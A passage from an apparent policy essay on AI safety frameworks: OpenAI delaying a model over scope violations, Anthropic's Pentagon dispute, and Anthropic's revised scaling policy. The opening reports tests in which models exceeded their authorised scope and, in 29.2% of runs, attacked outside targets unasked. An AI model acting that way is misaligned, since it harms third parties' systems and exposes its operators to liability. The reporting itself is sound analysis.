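At the end of September Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Customers would probably have demanded this apparently expensive safeguard, since a business could face lawsuits if its agent attacked somebody else's network.

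Tests of the earlier Astra model show how serious such a fault can be. The Next Web reports that the British government's AI Security Institute switched off the model's hacking filters and gave it tasks in a simulation. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed an attack on outside targets that nobody had asked for, which any business would call a defect. OpenAI's framework may have contributed to the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, since it also calls for safeguards against misalignment in some cases. But its thresholds mostly concern a model's capabilities, and the reported problem was that this model acted without permission.

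### Anthropic's refusal to the Pentagon

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is a clearer case of a company risking revenue to keep limits on its models. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts it from the appeal court's opinion. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work, but its contracts still barred the use of Claude for autonomous lethal warfare or the mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and it refused two days later.

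On 3 March Hegseth formally declared that using Claude in the department's systems was a supply chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier on security grounds. The department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the government could also stop its contractors and subcontractors from using Claude. Nolan reports that Anthropic, in its filing for investors, warned that other customers might demand extra contractual protections and that the dispute could harm its reputation however the litigation ended.

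Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts because the government had relied on two laws. In August a federal court in California ruled for the company, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against it for speaking out. In September an appeal court in Washington ruled against Anthropic, two to one. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the appeal court thought it reasonable to worry that Claude might refuse to cooperate during a military operation. Part of the evidence was that Anthropic had said one possible operation would violate its terms of use. The company asked the full appeal court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

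Profit is a poor explanation for why Anthropic kept the two limits, but it doesn't follow that its framework was the cause. The limits were in Anthropic's contracts and terms of use. The framework covers different dangers, which Williams and Freund list as chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and the automation of AI research. Anthropic could have had the same terms and the same dispute without a framework.

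The leaders' convictions are a better explanation. There is also a commercial one, because giving in might have damaged Anthropic's reputation with other customers or led some staff to leave. The company gained many large customers later that year, so the refusal may have cost it less than seemed likely, or even helped. But in February, with the government threatening to shut it out of federal work, Anthropic couldn't have counted on that.

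On 24 February, the day of Hegseth's ultimatum, Anthropic published the version of its framework that removed its commitment to pause. That week, its leaders dropped a promise that could have been very costly to keep, while defending a costly limit that wasn't in the framework. They seem to have cared more about whether they still believed in a restriction than about which document contained it. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an otherwise critical article, credits the company for its stand against the Pentagon and places more hope in developers that take a stand when an issue arises than in promises to take one later.

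The outcome may also make other developers more cautious about setting such limits. Seventeen former national security officials told the appeal court that companies can't keep their promises to develop AI safely if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to exclusion, MeriTalk reports. If they are right, the Pentagon has made safeguards commercially riskier for every developer that wants government contracts.

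### The promise Anthropic withdrew

Before February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed it not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. But if a competitor was reaching that level of capability without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic could lower its own, provided it acknowledged the danger and pressed the US government to act.

Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic used to start from strict future requirements and would relax them only if competitors fell short. Under the new version, it starts from weaker requirements and will strengthen them if others do the same or if it has a clear lead.

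The company kept its ASL-3 protections, including the weapons classifiers. It also promised to make a significant effort to match any competitor's safeguard that is more effective and costs about the same. It will publish reports on its models' risks every three to six months, publish a roadmap of safety goals, and publicly grade itself against those goals.

Anthropic gave three main reasons for the change. Tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, so crossing one didn't persuade other companies or governments to act. The political climate had turned against regulation. And a single company might find the strictest requirements impossible to meet. Anthropic also argued that if it slowed down alone, less responsible developers would take the lead and Anthropic could no longer do useful safety research.

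A pause would also have been extremely expensive. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing for investors to mean that the company will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to improve AI. A long pause in development would prevent that. Anthropic's safety argument and its commercial interest therefore both favoured dropping the promise, and we can't tell from the decision alone which mattered more.

Critics mostly objected to the broken promise rather than to the new plan. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* accepts that admitting the change was better than silently breaking the commitment, but argues that people had relied on the commitment when making important decisions. The article quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong. He thinks the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that the company should still be held accountable for doing so.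 He says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding.

Other critics saw a pattern in Anthropic's assurances. Ruben Bloom recalled Anthropic staff telling him in 2022 that the company wouldn't advance the frontier of AI capabilities. When that assurance lapsed, he said, they pointed to the safety policy instead. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for decades, said he had never trusted the policy.

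Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, replied that the company had misjudged how the political environment would develop. He thinks the new commitments still have some force, because they let outsiders verify more of what Anthropic does. Williams and Freund first reacted badly to the revision but later became more positive, mainly because they value the new roadmap and risk reports. They worried less than others about the loss of the pause commitment, partly because they already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause.

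If they were right about that, the commitment never had much effect on whether Anthropic would stop. Nobody can check, because the company withdrew it before any model had clearly triggered it. Anthropic's decision to keep the classifiers is more informative. Its researchers had reported in January that these could run at a small fraction of their earlier cost, so in February the company was keeping a part of its framework that had become cheap to follow while dropping the promise that could have halted its business.

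The old wording did constrain the company somewhat, though. Karnofsky pushed for the revision for about a year and calls the process long and difficult. But he adds that the old policy never led staff to sacrifice everything else for its goals.

Now that the promise is gone, Anthropic has less reason to deny that a model has crossed a threshold. It can be more candid about danger, but with fewer consequences, because it can now publish a report concluding that the risk is unacceptably high and release the model anyway. Williams and Freund expect this to cause less public alarm than deploying a model in breach of the old commitment would have.
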